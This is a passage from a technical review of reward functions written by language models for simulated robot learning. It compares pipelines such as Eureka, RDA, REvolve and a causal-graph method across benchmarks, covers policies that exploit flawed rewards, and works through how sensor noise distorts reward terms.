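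| Reward | ManiSkill: success | ManiSkill: follows instruction | HumanoidBench: success | HumanoidBench: follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal while staying in contact with it. Eureka's policy threw the package to the goal. This counted as a success because the task score measures only whether the package arrives, but the policy's rating for following the instruction was 0.28. Within two rounds, RDA's early rewards produced a policy that always got the package to the goal, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso and was rated 0.30. RDA then changed the reward code so that forward motion earned nothing unless both hands were touching the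 package, and by the last round the rating had risen to 0.68.

The comparison of ratings favours RDA because its search uses a vision-language model for much the same job as the one that produced the ratings, while Eureka's search had no such information. The thrown package is stronger evidence than the averages, since anyone who watches the video can see that the robot didn't push it. The expert-written rewards also did very badly on the humanoid tasks, so beating them there proves little.

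### Six pipelines under the same conditions

Each of these studies used its own tasks, language model and training budget, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduced a benchmark called BIRD to deal with this. It implements 14 published methods in one framework and compares six of them: Eureka, RDA, CARD and three that search in more elaborate ways. One of these, REvolve, keeps several separate populations of reward functions and combines the better ones. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function.

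The comparison covers 21 tasks in four suites:

- Meta-World: ten tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer
- MuJoCo: five tasks with simple simulated bodies
- Assistax: four tasks in which an arm helps a person, for example by scratching an itch
- HumanoidBench: walking and crawling

Every method trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, except CARD, which trained four. The researchers repeated each search ten times on the first two suites and five times on the others. They ran CARD only on the first two.

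REvolve had the best results on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another by more than the statistical uncertainty. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than you would expect given that its budget was about a tenth of theirs.

A strong learning algorithm solves several of the Meta-World tasks with almost any reasonable reward, which makes it harder to compare rewards. The researchers therefore deliberately used a weaker algorithm for Meta-World and MuJoCo. Even so, the published methods were already close to the maximum score on six of the ten Meta-World tasks, so a high success rate on those tasks is weak evidence that the reward is good.

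Human-written rewards also helped most of the methods considerably. On three of the four suites, Eureka, REvolve and two other methods used the environment's own reward to choose which candidate to keep, although the language model never saw that reward. Results from those suites therefore can't show that a pipeline would work on a task with no existing reward. RDA is the exception because it ranks candidates by video alone, but its results were less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench.

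### Which parts of the pipeline matter

The BIRD researchers also tested 30 design choices, by adding them one at a time to Eureka, RDA or CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the policy from the point in training at which it earned the most under that reward, instead of the policy at the end
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the score
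- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

The simulator's source code, advice on writing rewards, and feedback on individual reward terms were among the choices with no clear benefit. The feedback result conflicts with Eureka's, where removing the per-term values clearly reduced performance. The tasks may explain the difference, since Ma and colleagues found the largest drops on tasks with many state variables, or GPT-4 may have needed more guidance than Claude Opus 5. The effects also varied a lot between tasks, so a choice with no clear average benefit might still help on some of them.

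Revising reward functions over several rounds helped on only some tasks. When Eureka was limited to 16 candidate reward functions, writing them all at once worked about as well as writing them over several rounds on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), writing them all at once gave the worst results. Ma and colleagues had earlier found that two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single round of 32 on both of their benchmarks.

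The two studies also differ on how original the rewards are. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's rewards on the Isaac Gym tasks mostly correlated weakly with the expert's, and in a few cases negatively. BIRD's Meta-World rewards had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the environment's own, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. On MuJoCo the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, or correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.6. The two studies' correlations are not directly comparable, because EPIC ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. Ma and colleagues also found lower correlations on harder tasks, and many of the Meta-World tasks are easy.

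### A recipe tuned on four tasks

BIRD's strongest evidence that a pipeline can generalise comes from one that was tuned on a few tasks and then tested on many others. Its researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on the four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not already mastered. The last configuration, ERA-U, raised the success rate on those tasks by 0.21 over RDA (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32). It adds five fairly simple changes. For example, the language model describes its design before writing the code, the vision-language model receives numerical states as well as images, and the pipeline keeps its current best reward until a new one beats it.

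A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking the candidates by the environment's own reward, or by its success test on Meta-World, instead of by ratings of videos. The researchers did no further tuning for it. They ranked all the methods over the 21 tasks with a rating system like the one used for chess players, in which each method gains or loses points according to how often it beats the others. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when they left out the four tuning tasks, and also when they left out all seven tasks used at any point in development.

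These results show that improvements to a pipeline can carry over to other tasks and robots. Tuning the pipeline on a robot arm also helped with simulated runners and assistive robots, and ERA-U ranked second without using the benchmark's score or the environment's reward during its search. But the ranking is relative, so a method can come first on a task where every method does badly. The older methods also had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks where the methods' results differed.

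In some configurations, the tuning experiments also checked each candidate reward before training on it, by testing whether it gave a higher total to a scripted expert's trajectory than to a random policy's. All of the roughly 600 candidates passed, and the researchers dropped the check. The model's rewards therefore reliably scored very good behaviour above very bad behaviour, but the check did not test whether they scored a success above a near miss, which is harder.

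### High scores for unnatural behaviour

A pipeline that optimises a task score is limited by how well that score measures what people want. In 2023, Ma and colleagues trained a humanoid to run as fast as possible. A person then watched the result and described in words what to change, and the new policy ran a little slower. Of 20 people who compared videos of the two policies, a large majority preferred the slower one.

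For BIRD, two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, except on MuJoCo, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's score for the same clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Suite | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
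|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations on the last two suites seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters' judgements were more generous than the benchmark's scores. A clip may show the arm reaching the person and holding a sensible pose, but the camera is too far away to show whether the tool touches the right place, so the benchmark's scores may well be more accurate. The correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76.

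HumanoidBench scored policies higher than the human raters did. Its reward is based on staying upright and moving forward at the right speed, and many policies achieved this by flailing. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the target reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training caused this, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned similar rewards, so the problem is the benchmark's own hand-written reward. A pipeline that ranks its candidates by this reward will keep those that produce such behaviour. The correlation of 0.26 is less informative than these examples because it covers only two tasks and most of the human ratings were close to zero.

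Unnatural behaviour can also be dangerous. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the environment's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

The only two raters both worked on the study, so they are a small and unrepresentative sample. On the clips that both rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Such disagreements have little effect on the humanoid result, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on that suite were the lowest possible.

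RDA and ERA-U replace the score with a vision-language model, but such a model can be less accurate than human raters on good policies. On low-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark's score as the human ratings were. On high-scoring policies, they differed from that score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. The model's ratings are therefore least useful late in a search, when the pipeline has to choose between good policies.

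### Flips and other unfamiliar skills

Well-known benchmarks are also weaker tests of generality if the language model saw them during training. Ma and colleagues chose tasks released around or after GPT-4's training cutoff, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen much about them. Newer models may have seen both the tasks and the expert rewards, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists among its limitations.

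In *MimicAgent*, Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues (2026) tried Eureka on more unusual skills, five of which had no existing score. The four-legged Go2 robot had to trot and bound. The Go2-W, which has a wheel on each leg, had to do a front flip, a side flip and three invented movements: lifting diagonal pairs of legs while rolling, scuttling diagonally like a crab, and turning back and forth in ever smaller swings.

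Eureka ran with its default settings, which generate 80 candidate rewards per skill. Nayak and colleagues wrote a task score for each new skill. The score for the side flip measured whether the robot completed the rotation in the air and ended upright. They compared Eureka with their own system, MimicAgent, in which a language model writes a program for the motion itself, specifying where the body and feet should be at each moment. A policy is then trained to follow this motion. The motion doesn't have to be physically possible, because the policy learns to approximate it.

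Fifty-seven raters scored from 1 to 5 how well each video matched its description. MimicAgent scored much higher than Eureka on five of the seven skills. It led by 3.5 points on both flips, so Eureka averaged at most 1.5 there. MimicAgent scored 4.5 to Eureka's 2.1 on the crab scuttle and 4.4 to 2.6 on the trot, and it led by 2.3 points on the movement with diagonal pairs of legs. All methods got low ratings on bounding, where raters preferred policies based on hand-drawn motions. Eureka was clearly better on the back-and-forth turning, at 4.3 to 2.6.

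Nayak and colleagues suggest that Eureka struggled on the wheeled robot because that robot has more joints to control, but the ratings don't fit this explanation very well. Eureka's best result was on the wheeled robot, and its trot on the ordinary Go2 was mediocre. No skill appears on both robots, so the effect of the body can't be separated from the effect of the movement. The type of skill may matter more. Turning back and forth is easy to express as a target speed that changes over time, and a robot can get closer to it gradually. A flip offers much less partial progress to score. If no candidate's policy gets the robot off the ground, the pipeline can't use the task score to identify which reward came closest.

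The researchers had an interest in the result because they designed the winning system, chose the skills and wrote the scores that guided Eureka. An abstract for an earlier version of *MimicAgent* reported that raters preferred the system to Eureka on every skill, but the later version includes a skill on which Eureka won. Eureka had the advantage of a score for each skill, which MimicAgent lacked, and the two systems used similar amounts of computing, at 46 hours of graphics-processor time per skill for Eureka and 51 for MimicAgent.

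But Eureka had to divide that time among 80 policies. Each one trained for 3,000 iterations on 4,096 simulated robots, whereas MimicAgent's single policy trained for 10,000 iterations on 32,768. If every iteration collected the same number of steps per robot, MimicAgent's policy got about 27 times as much experience as each of Eureka's. Nayak and colleagues argue that longer training couldn't have made up for a reward that doesn't describe the skill. They are right about such rewards, but they don't report training Eureka's best rewards for longer, so some of them may have been better than they looked in the videos. The large number of raters makes the average rating of a given video fairly precise, to within a few tenths of a point, but another Eureka search might have produced a very different policy.

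MimicAgent also reuses its reward, in a sense. People wrote a single formula that measures how closely the robot follows the planned motion, and it applies to every skill because the motion is an input. In a larger test, policies trained this way matched the description for 47 of 51 skills, according to the researchers' own check. The four failures were all jumps or turns on the spot. For this type of skill, a robot that moved its joints as planned but stayed in place would still have earned 96.5% to 99.3% of the maximum tracking reward.

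### What a benchmark average measures

A pipeline that does well across a benchmark has found a working reward for most of the tasks by running a new search each time. BIRD's main experiments took about 1,500 separate searches. Some methods passed a trained policy from one round to the next, but only within a search. Nobody tested the reward for opening a drawer on a door, or used one robot arm's reward to train another arm.

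Eureka's main benchmark comes closest to testing reuse in its final evaluation, where Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each finished reward. They used the same task, robot and physics as during the search, so this shows only that the reward works from more than one random starting point.

An average is also a poor predictor of how the pipeline will do on the next task. Eureka's ratings on the wheeled robot ranged from 4.3 for one skill to 1.5 or less for two others. Each skill used the same settings and had a hand-written score.

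## Held-out tests: reusing rewards and reward knowledge on unseen tasks

A held-out test takes something developed on one set of tasks and tries it unchanged on others. For rewards written by language models, researchers have carried over finished reward code, individual reward terms, knowledge about which terms are useful, and trained policies. They call all of these generalisation, so it helps to check what each test kept fixed.

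*RF-Agent* (2026) describes a pipeline that organises its search over rewards as a tree. It tests the pipeline on two unusual tasks for a simulated four-legged ant, in case the language model had memorised rewards for the common ones. When the ant had to lie on its back with its feet in the air, the pipeline scored 0.73, compared with 0.64 for Eureka and 0.12 for training on the success test alone. The pipeline wrote a new reward for each task and carried nothing over from earlier ones, so this result concerns how well the pipeline generalises.

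### Finished reward code in a new environment

Very few studies reuse finished reward code unchanged. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest test, with a simulated car that sees the road through a camera. GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards in each of seven rounds. People compared pairs of driving videos, and their preferences determined which rewards the pipeline kept.

Hazra and colleagues then used the best reward to train new policies from scratch in two new environments. One had lanes and a completely different landscape but similar traffic. The other had more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring at once. They compared this reward with one from a version of Eureka that also used human feedback, and with an expert's reward whose weights they had tuned by exhaustive search.

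| Reward | New landscape: steps driven, out of 1,500 | Heavier traffic: steps driven, out of 1,000 | Heavier traffic: task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | 710 | 71 | 0.48 |
| Eureka | 759 | 99 | 0.57 |
| REvolve | 1,146 | 135 | 0.68 |
| None (human driver) | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.75 |

The REvolve reward did best in both new environments, as it had in the original one. This is some evidence that a better reward stays better when the environment changes. In heavier traffic, however, the car lasted only 135 steps on average. The task score makes this result look much better than it was, since the human driver drove more than seven times as long but scored only slightly higher.

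Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision network was the cause, because it sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. That may be right, but they didn't run a new search in heavy traffic, so it isn't clear whether a reward written for those conditions would have done better. Training also needed so much compute that they used only two random seeds.

Heavier traffic changes the dynamics the learner faces, because those include the other cars' movements, but the car itself handled as before. A closer equivalent for robots would keep the reward code fixed and change the friction, the mass or the body. Hazra and colleagues also wrote rewards for a humanoid and a robot hand, but they didn't test reuse there because the simulator has only one version of each environment. Controlled tests of this kind on robots are very hard to find.

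Outside robotics, *DCoPilot* (2026) describes a pipeline for controlling data centres that is designed for reuse. A language model writes the form of the reward, and some numbers in it change with the operator's requirements. The pipeline trains policies on each candidate reward under extreme settings of the environment and the reward. This resembles scoring candidates across a range of dynamics, which would have exposed the contact bonus in the theory section's example.

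### Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

A reward can also stop working when the physics stays the same and the learning algorithm changes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied this with rewards that people write by hand. (Their survey of 24 practitioners is the source of the 92% figure that Eureka cites.)

The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

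Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate during training. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. They then compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that experts had written, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

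Chance probably lowers these correlations, because each reward got only ten training runs per setting and many of the rewards may be about equally good. But chance can't explain the largest differences, which remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme comparisons up to 1,000 times. With one reward, agents spent at least four times as many steps fed at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

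They also gave 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, meaning that one of their earlier rewards clearly beat the submitted one under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

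The definition is rather loose because it doesn't require the submitted reward to have been better with the participant's own algorithm. It therefore also counts people who simply made a bad final choice.

Another result from the same study is closer to a test of reward reuse. The participants' rewards were supposed to work wherever the food and water were. The best policy was correct under 25 of the 30 rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 14 when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policies directly, so a weak learning algorithm can't explain the drop.

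One participant's reward gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and slightly less than 0 for being both. When food and water are three steps apart, an agent that has just drunk has about a 73% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again. When they are nine steps apart, the chance is 39%, and the agent does better by staying at the water and collecting 0.5 per step. This is the same failure as waiting for the contact bonus on a slicker table.

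Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was in itself, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. A language model could easily make the same mistake.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, rather than as a complete statement of the goal. In a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, the robot would consider several goals that fit this evidence and plan cautiously. The pipelines in the previous section instead pass the reward straight to the learning algorithm.

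These pipelines also automate the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied, and do a lot more of it. Eureka tests all its candidates with the same algorithm and settings, so some of the winning rewards probably succeeded because of those settings.

### Reusing parts of a reward

Some terms of a reward might transfer to a new task even if the whole reward doesn't. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a pipeline that stores reward terms as separate modules, each with a name, a description and its own code. In every round, the language model proposes three revised versions of this collection. The pipeline trains a policy on a weighted sum of each version's modules, then merges the modules from the successful versions. If all three versions score well below the best result so far, it returns to the previous collection.

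The weights depend partly on the language model's judgement and partly on training data. The pipeline calculates how closely each module's value tracked the task score during training, allowing for a delay between the two. A module gets a larger weight if its value rises shortly before the score does.

The pipeline reuses modules only between rounds of the search for a single task. It starts each new task with an empty collection, so it cannot use a module that works for lifting a pot when it designs a reward for opening a bottle.

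On ten tasks for two robot hands, MLREF averaged 0.708, compared with 0.664 for Eureka and 0.651 for RF-Agent, although it had the best result on only two of them. To see whether the stored modules helped, Liu and colleagues removed them and repeated three tasks. The score fell from 0.313 to 0.085 for stacking blocks, fell slightly for a running ant, and didn't change for opening a bottle. The block-stacking result varied widely between training runs, so the evidence that the modules help is fairly weak.

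The same experiment produced some evidence that language-model pipelines overfit too. Liu and colleagues train each policy for 3,000 iterations during the search, then train new policies on the chosen reward for 20,000 iterations for the final evaluation. With the full system, the reward that scored highest in the search was also the best in the final evaluation on all three tasks. When they removed parts of the system, it often chose rewards that did well in the search but worse in the final evaluation. Those rewards may suit short training runs, or their search scores may have been high by chance, since picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to select an inflated one.

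*GRACE* (2025) reuses reward functions across tasks. A language model infers the reward code from an expert's demonstrations. When the method handles several tasks together, its search builds a library of reward functions that the tasks can share. The rewards also scored behaviour accurately on held-out data, but this doesn't show that they can train a policy in a new setting.

### A progress reward whose policy was transferred

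Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, use a reward with a much better theoretical claim to reuse. In this system, from October 2026, GPT-4o divides a task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It writes one function that identifies the current subtask and another, Φ, that measures overall progress. The reward is

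γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + a bonus if s' is a success

This is potential-based shaping added to a sparse reward, so under the conditions in the theory section it leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the dynamics are. Zhang and colleagues also used Φ itself as the reward. The total reward kept rising during training, but the success rate rose at first and then fell. As with the contact bonus, a policy can collect that reward by waiting.

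Their test on unseen tasks, however, transfers the policy, not the reward. They trained a policy to open a tap in the Meta-World simulator, then ran it without further training on closing a drawer, pressing a button and pressing the button of a coffee machine. They tested a second policy, trained to pick up and place an object, on four other tasks. Performance generally fell on the unseen tasks, and fell least for policies from the new system.

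These policies also take an encoding of the current subtask's description as input. When Zhang and colleagues removed this input, performance on the unseen tasks dropped considerably, so the shared wording of the subtasks seems to explain much of the transfer. Nobody used the tap's progress function to train a policy for a drawer, and it would probably have to be rewritten for that because it measures progress on a tap.

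The study reuses finished reward code only as a baseline. For seven tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on rewards that Xie and colleagues had published with *Text2Reward*. Those rewards were written for the same seven tasks, so at most the training set-up was new.

### Learning which reward terms matter

The most ambitious held-out test comes from Yang and colleagues, who in June 2026 presented the Causal Reward World Model (CRWM). They carry over a graph that shows which reward terms affect success. For each new task, a language model uses the graph to write new reward code, without any rounds of revision. They build and use the graph as follows:

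1. Eureka and a related pipeline called URDP generate about 140 reward functions for the training tasks, each with three to eight terms. The researchers give equivalent terms a common name, so that the position of a pot and the position of a pair of scissors both become "object position".
2. For each reward function, they try 30 random sets of weights and train a policy on each, which makes 4,200 policies. They record every policy's task score and how the variables behind the terms change from step to step.
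3. An existing model for finding causal relationships in data, LimiX, uses the weights and task scores to estimate a rough graph.
4. An optimisation procedure corrects this graph using the step-by-step recordings.
5. The researchers drop the weak links and put the remaining ones in the language model's prompt as a list of causes, effects and strengths. They instruct the model to give a weight of zero to any term that has no path to the task score.

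Varying the weights makes this more than a search for correlations. In one example from the data, raising the weight on grasping from 0.15 to 0.5 while keeping the other three weights fixed increased the task score from 0.19 to 0.42. Raising the weight on the object's position from 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.8 changed the score from 0.42 to 0.46 and then 0.38. Since only one weight changed each time, the other weights can't explain these differences, though chance could explain the smaller ones.

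The correction in step 4 deals with effects that occur only at certain moments, such as when a ball hits a hand. Let s be the list of variables at one step. The procedure predicts the list at the next step as M(s)s, where

M(s) = G ⊙ (1 + T(s))

G is the graph, written as a table with a number for every possible link. T(s) is a neural network's adjustment for the current situation, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A link that is zero in G stays zero whatever the adjustment. Training penalises loops in G. It also penalises departures from the rough graph, especially for links that LimiX rated as strong. At the end, the researchers keep G and discard T. In a task where one hand throws a ball to the other, this procedure removed a spurious link for the ball's speed and added a missing one for the force of impact.

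The graph shows what helps training in one simulator, with whatever learning algorithm produced the 4,200 policies. Given Booth and colleagues' results, it is risky to assume the same reward terms matter equally with another algorithm.

### Results on six unseen tasks

Yang and colleagues built the graph from 14 of the 20 two-handed Dexterity tasks and tested it on the other six. The success rate averaged 0.85 and was 0.92 for throwing two objects between the hands, 0.87 for lifting a pot and 0.88 for pouring from a kettle. These results were about as good as URDP's after one to four rounds of revision, and Eureka needed four rounds to reach its own best results. Without the graph, the same language model's rewards almost never worked on the pot and kettle tasks.

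Some of the unseen tasks closely resemble others in the suite. Five of the suite's 20 tasks involve passing or throwing objects from one hand to the other. At least two of these were in the test set and at least one was in the training set, so this type of task wasn't entirely new to the graph.

The ablations show how much depends on getting the graph right:

| Version | Average success on the six unseen tasks |
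|---|---|
| Full method | 0.85 |
| Rough graph as a fixed constraint | 0.38 |
| No rough graph | 0.36 |
| No adjustment for the current situation | 0.35 |
| Graph guessed by the language model | 0.09 |

In the last version, the language model inferred the graph from the task description and the list of variables, with no training data. The drop to 0.09 shows that the experiments supplied information the model didn't have. But it also reflects the strict prompt, which requires the model to set even an essential term to zero if the guessed graph has no path from that term to the task score. A wrong graph may therefore be worse than none, and the middle rows suggest that even a graph based on some real data can be wrong enough to lose most of the benefit.

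The main uncertainty about the 0.85 is how Yang and colleagues calculated it. The language model wrote 16 candidate rewards for each task, and they don't explain how they got one success rate from the 16. If it is the average, the method is very reliable. If it is the best, then "zero-shot", their term for the method, means only that the model didn't revise its rewards. Someone would still have to train 16 policies for each task and use a task score to pick the best one. Choosing the best of 16 can also raise the success rate a lot. If each candidate had an independent 20% chance of working, at least one would work 97% of the time.

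The unguided model also got 16 candidates, so the comparison with it is fair either way. Picking the best candidate affects the comparison with Eureka less than it might seem, because Eureka does this too. Eureka's four rounds of revision after the first batch bring its total to 80 policies per task, compared with 16 for the new method.

The method moves much of the trial and error to an earlier stage. Training the 4,200 policies takes about 50 hours on eight graphics processors, and a round of revision takes about one hour. If a user would otherwise run four rounds per task, the graph needs about 13 new tasks to save as much time as the training took, not counting the work of generating the original 140 rewards.

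Yang and colleagues also counted how often the other pipelines' rewards failed on the 20 tasks. With 21.2% of Eureka's rewards, both reward and success stayed near zero throughout training. Another 10.4% led to reward hacking. The figures for URDP were 12.6% and 4.7%. These percentages cover all the rewards the pipelines generated, including those later rejected, so they aren't failure rates for the final rewards. For rewards written with the graph, Yang and colleagues show training curves without either problem but give no matching percentages.

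### From two hands to a single arm

Yang and colleagues also tested the graph on single robot arms in ManiSkill2, a different simulator. This time they built it from all 20 Dexterity tasks. The language model ignored variables that the arms don't have, such as finger positions, and wrote a new reward for each task. New policies trained with these rewards succeeded 64% of the time at picking up a cube, 89% at opening a cabinet door and 80% at turning a tap. Eureka needed up to six rounds of revision for similar results.

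The two robots are very different, so this result suggests that some knowledge about reward terms is not specific to one body. However, the researchers chose tasks whose relevant variables were already in the graph. The method can't handle other tasks, such as those with liquids or soft objects, unless someone adds the missing variables and collects more data.

These tasks may also need the graph less than the two-handed ones. Xie and colleagues found that a language model's first attempt often works for a single arm, and picking up a cube was one of their tasks. A 64% success rate there is good for an unrevised reward, but it doesn't show how much the graph contributed.

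### Scoring recordings from a physical robot

Yang and colleagues also tested their rewards on data from a real robot, the CASBOT W1, which has arms on a wheeled base. People controlled it remotely to pick up a cube, lift a pot and open a pair of scissors. For each task, they recorded 25 successful and 25 failed attempts. They ran the reward code over each recording and calculated the average reward per step.

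Pairing every success with every failure gives 25 × 25 = 625 pairs per task. The accuracy is the share of pairs in which the success got the higher average reward, so guessing would give 50%.

| Reward | Cube | Pot | Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the graph | 62.5% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| With the graph | 99.6% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even though the 625 pairs come from only 50 recordings. A reward that ranked 50 recordings at random would usually score between about 34% and 66%, so all three unguided results are consistent with random ranking.

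In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, every candidate reward passed a similar check, but a random policy produced the failures used in it. A person who tries to lift a pot and fails does much of the task correctly, so that failure is harder to tell from a success. The two studies also used different language models.

Two of the three tasks, the pot and the scissors, are also among the 20 simulated Dexterity tasks. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the graph for this test came from 14 of those tasks or all 20. The pot was in the test set of the 14/6 split, so it was unseen only if they used the smaller graph. The overlap can't fully explain the results, because the best one was for the cube, which isn't a Dexterity task.

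Yang and colleagues conclude that the rewards remain valid on physical hardware, but their evidence supports only the claim that the rewards can tell people's successful attempts from their failed ones when scoring recorded trajectories. They did not train a policy on these rewards for the real robot, and no policy controlled the robot during the recordings.

Training a robot with the reward would be a harder test, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The people controlling the robot were trying to do the task, so their failures are unlikely to include behaviour that exploits a flaw in the reward, such as holding the scissors slightly open. A reward could score close to 100% on the recordings and still be easy to exploit.

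## Sensor noise, delay and hidden state: analysis and controlled tests

When a robot computes the reward from its own sensors, noisy, late or missing readings affect the reward as well as the policy. A policy can often learn to cope with poor observations, but a wrong reward changes what it learns to do.

### Observations and beliefs

The usual model of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends the standard Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and an observation model Z, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The reward still depends on the true state, although the agent receives only observations.

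One observation rarely identifies the state, so the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates its belief b to

b'(s') ∝ Z(o | s', a) × Σₛ T(s' | s, a) b(s)

T gives the transition probabilities. The sum predicts the agent's current state, and Z then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely.

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) uses the classic Tiger problem as an example of hidden state. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door, which brings a reward or a penalty, or listen, which gives a noisy clue. If the clue is right 85% of the time and the agent starts with no idea, it is 85% sure where the tiger is after one clue and 97% sure after two that agree. Listening is useful only because it improves the agent's belief, so an agent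 that could see the tiger would have no reason to listen.

### What 1 cm of noise does to three reward terms

Suppose a robot measures an object's distance from a target 50 times a second, and each reading has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. How this noise affects the reward depends on the form of the reward term that uses the distance.

A penalty on the squared distance is the safest. If the true distance is d and the error is ε, the average penalty is

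E[(d + ε)²] = d² + 1

in square centimetres. The extra 1 is the same wherever the object is, so the best place for it is still the target. The individual rewards are noisier, which may slow training down.

This depends on the noise being the same everywhere. If the robot's arm hides the object from the camera and the error rises to 3 cm, the average penalty for an object on the target is 9 instead of 1. The robot would then be penalised less, on average, for leaving the object in clear view up to 2.8 cm from the target than for putting it on the target behind the arm.

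The exponential terms in the pushing reward also keep their optimum, but they become flatter around it. With 1 cm of noise along both axes of the table, the average value of exp(−5 × distance) is 0.940 on the target and 0.926 at 1 cm away. The difference is 0.014, compared with 0.049 without noise, so closing the last centimetre adds much less reward.

A success test is far more fragile. Suppose it gives a bonus when the measured distance is under 2 cm, and the object is really 4 cm away. The test passes if the error is below −2 cm, which happens 2.3% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one false success is

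1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If the robot can collect the bonus only once per episode, holding the object 4 cm away for 100 steps earns 90% of the bonus on average. If success also ends the episode, the robot usually stops before it has done the task.

The third case is a velocity calculated from successive readings, which are 0.02 seconds apart. Each reading has an independent error of 1 cm, so the velocity has an error of √2 × 1 cm ÷ 0.02 s, or about 71 cm/s. For an object moving at 10 cm/s, that error is about seven times the true speed.

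The effect of this noise on training depends on how the reward uses the velocity. If the reward is the speed towards the target, most of the noise cancels over an episode, because each reading's error is added once and subtracted once. Over 100 steps, the average velocity is wrong by only about 0.7 cm/s. For the same reason, a potential-based term calculated from noisy readings leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the potential is zero at the end of the episode.

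If the reward counts only movement towards the target, the noise doesn't cancel, and a stationary object appears to approach at 28 cm/s on average. A penalty for moving faster than 25 cm/s would apply to a stationary object 72% of the time.

Smaller errors disrupt fewer reward terms. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) trains a simulated robot hand with position errors of up to 2 mm. These errors are too small to trigger the 2 cm test from 4 cm away. But if they were equally likely to take any value in that range, a velocity calculated at 50 readings a second would still be off by about 8 cm/s.

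### Which of these terms language models write

Generated rewards often contain all three kinds of term. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the language model's rewards for simulated runners can use velocity, position and control effort. For the Eureka baseline in *RDA*, Lee and colleagues instructed the language model to combine a large one-time reward for success with a weighted sum of terms, each between 0 and 1.

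The distance terms would probably survive moderate noise. The success bonus is a bigger worry because it is large and easy to trigger by mistake. Noise can also bias a term that is limited to a fixed range. For example, if a progress term reaches its maximum of 1 at the target, noise there can only lower it.

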